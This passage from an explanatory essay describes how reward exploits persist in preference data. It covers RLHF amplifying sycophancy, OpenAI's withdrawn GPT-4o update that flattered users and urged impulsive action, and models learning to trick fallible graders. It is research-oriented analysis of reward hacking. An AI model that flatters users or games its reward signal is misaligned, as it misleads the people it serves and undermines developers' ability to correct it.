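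Labels that raters gave before they learned to resist an exploit still tend to favor it in the training data. Suppose every rater on a ten-week project learns to resist the exploit at the end of week seven. Only 30% of the labels come from after that point. The exploit wins 56% of encounters in the full dataset, and training raises its share of outputs from 20% to about 45%.

A developer can avoid this by training only on recent labels. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its Llama 3 models mainly on the latest batches of preference data. It did so to keep the data close to the current policy's outputs, but this would also drop choices that raters made as beginners. In the ten-week example, training on the last three weeks would use only labels from adapted raters. If the experienced raters had left before those weeks, however, it would discard the labels from raters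 who resisted the exploit and keep the newcomers' mistakes.

### Catching the obvious cases first

The table treats the exploit as one feature with one reward gap, but some instances of an exploit are much easier to spot than others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia analyse a case with such variation, comparing answers that agree with a user's false belief to answers that correct it.

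Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in reward between the two kinds of answer. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. When the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward if and only if the average log-odds is positive. That average can be negative even if people mildly prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because strong preferences for the correcting answer in the other pairs have larger log-odds and can outweigh the mild ones.

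Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth pair the flattery is blatant, and they choose it only 10% of the time. The agreeing answer still wins slightly more than half of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−2.20) ≈ −0.04

Agreeing answers therefore earn slightly less on average. If the developer optimises the policy only gently, it will agree with users slightly less often.

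Shapira and colleagues also show that strong optimisation can reverse the result, because training then depends on the highest-reward answers and hardly at all on the average. In this example, with β at 0.2 and a starting model that agrees with the user 30% of the time, the trained policy drops the blatant flattery but agrees 51% of the time, using the subtle flattery that people mildly prefer.

Raters will probably learn to catch blatant cases first. The calculation suggests that a reward model could then look unbiased on average while still leaving the policy with a subtler version of the same exploit.

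To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

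The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and the test doesn't show how much of the remaining bias came from raters. The mathematics also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. Training should have little effect on questions where the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer whatever the user believes.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer the answer that repeats it. Anthropic's crowdworkers did both in 2022. Shapira and colleagues do not test this conjecture, but if it is right, a developer could reduce the bias without training raters, by having someone else judge each answer.

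### Writing the discovery down

Written rules remain after a rater leaves and takes her skill with her, so new raters can read them before their first comparison. Ouyang and colleagues revised the instructions for InstructGPT's labelers throughout the project as they gave feedback, fixed confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. The version for the final evaluations listed avoiding overly long or rambling answers as part of being helpful. It also allowed labelers to prefer a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one, except on high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice.

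New instructions don't change old labels, however. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a team labelling research papers kept its definitions in a shared document and added difficult cases as they came up in meetings. It changed the labels only in ways that kept earlier work usable, usually by merging narrow categories into a broad one. Preference data can't be updated this way, because a record that one answer beat another doesn't show which the rater would have chosen if she had known to check the quotations.

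The alternative is to label the items again. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of results from clinical trial abstracts, revised its labels for 500 abstracts after changing its guidelines and labelled 140 more under the new version. Relabelling 100,000 comparisons at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. For exploits that a program can find, relabelling only the comparisons that contain them would take 250 hours if they made up 5% of the total.

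Many projects have no detailed rule to revise. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that collection protocols tend to leave the criteria vague, especially when the raters are experts, and rely on the reward model to infer them from the raters' choices. The paper warns that experts also use lazy shortcuts to judge citations, and suggests clear rubrics or tools that help raters understand the cited material. When Zhang and colleagues collected preferences in five countries, they told participants to rely solely on their own opinions. Warning participants about long answers would have defeated the purpose, since a liking for long answers was one of the preferences the researchers might want to record.

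Staff can also spread a discovery by adding new gold questions that contain the exploit, or by giving raters the information they lack. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had raters mark each step of a mathematical solution as good, bad or neutral, and showed them the correct final answer. The researchers thought the answer would help raters sort out their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. A known answer helps new raters as much as experienced ones, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with one.

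### Correcting the raters' bias in the statistics

A developer can also leave raters' habits alone and subtract their effect. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, did this for its ranking of models by adding measures of style to the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A) + γ × (s(B) − s(A))))

Here s is a feature such as length, and γ is how much voters favour it. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates r and γ together, and the ranking then uses r alone. LMSYS controlled for length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Its successor, LMArena, later added emoji and emotional tone, according to *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Models with strong emotional appeal, such as Grok-3, fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

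Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* explains that the company also controlled for how long each answer took to load in its ranking from users' votes. Voters would have trouble noticing that loading time had affected their choice, and a reviewer looking at one vote at a time would never find out, but the effect becomes measurable across thousands of votes.

These corrections apply to rankings, but a developer could fit a reward model in the same way. However, subtraction also removes credit that a longer answer deserved, and the French site's adjusted ranking was no better at predicting results on outside tests.

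For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. They subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × (1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief, otherwise 0)

In the earlier example, a λ of about 0.18 would hold agreement at 30%. To use this method, a developer needs a program that detects agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes, and they did not test the correction in training.

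### When testers felt that something was off

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Some people noticed the problem with the update, but many more approved of the result, and OpenAI followed the majority. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

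Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than an honest one, and users' ratings score it 0.6 higher. If users' ratings count for a quarter of the total, the two differences cancel. If they count for more, training rewards flattery, however well the people behind the primary signal have learned to resist it. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the primary signal came from preference raters.

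Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. They were closer to adapted raters than the users were, though their job was to try out whole models.

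The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process also had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against favourable numbers. It launched because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote this account within days of the withdrawal and didn't report how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without those figures, we can't tell how much weight OpenAI should have given the warning when it made its choice. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such judgments even when the numbers look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy.

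The lasting fix relied on a change to the training reward, not on raters becoming warier. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and if the tests resembled the training score, they would overstate the improvement.

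### A complaint that someone could count

A more specific observation can be easier to act on, though it may still come late. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

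ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did not alarm OpenAI at first. When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced the cause to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of all mentions of goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had scored answers with words like "goblin" higher in 76% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit had also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI had reused the model's outputs as training examples.

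OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already started, so the company fell back on instructing that model to avoid them when working as a coding assistant. OpenAI doesn't attribute the original reward to human raters, so the case is evidence only about how long a discovery can take to reach a model. The fix came months after the first check, even though the words were easy to count. A developer would have much less to search for if a rater reported that answers cite studies "in a funny way".

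### What people still see in 2026

Many of the judgments used to train a model now come from AI feedback, in which a language model compares or scores outputs in place of a person. The model often follows a rubric, a written list of qualities to reward and penalise. LMArena wrote in October 2024 that developers optimised most language models against an AI judge or a reward model that approximates human preference. Innodata was still employing human raters when it made its cuts in October 2026, but public sources don't give the share of training comparisons that people still make.

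The *GPT-5 System Card* describes one alternative, in which OpenAI measured factual errors using a language model with web access that picked out the claims in each answer and checked them. People independently judged some of the same claims and agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The system card describes this grader as a way of evaluating finished models and doesn't say whether OpenAI also trained on its verdicts.

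A rater who checks one extracted claim is less exposed to a confident tone or an attractive layout than one who compares whole answers, so several exploits are less likely to work on her, but she also gets no practice at resisting them. She can't catch omissions either. For example, a legal answer that lacks a necessary caveat may contain no false claim to extract.

With a rubric, one person's discovery can take effect immediately. If someone notices that answers contain made-up statistics, staff can add an instruction to check statistics, and the grader can apply it to every new answer and regrade the old ones. Staff don't have to wait for a pool of raters to adapt, and the instruction stays in place when raters leave.

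A grader's mistakes are just as uniform. In the mixed-pool example, even raters who had not adapted rejected the exploit 35% of the time, which kept the reward gap to 0.62. If a single grader chose the exploit in 95% of encounters, the gap would be 2.94, and few dissenting choices would reveal the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that models can learn to "trick" fallible graders during training. A person who saw only the grader's scores could not notice this.

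Developers can guard against this by adding checks that don't rely on anyone's impression. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combined a reward model trained on preferences with checks of whether an answer was factually correct and followed the instructions. Small language models trained on the combined scores generally did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model's scores, especially on factual questions and following instructions.

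The people who remain would meet each exploit less often. Suppose a grader judges a million outputs and ten people check 1,000 of its verdicts between them. If 5% of the outputs they check contain an exploit that could fool a person, the ten will see about 50 cases in all, or five each. That is too few for most of them to learn a subtle pattern from experience, even if somebody corrected every mistake. But if one of them recognises the exploit and can describe it well enough to go into the rubric, that description can affect the grader's next million judgments.
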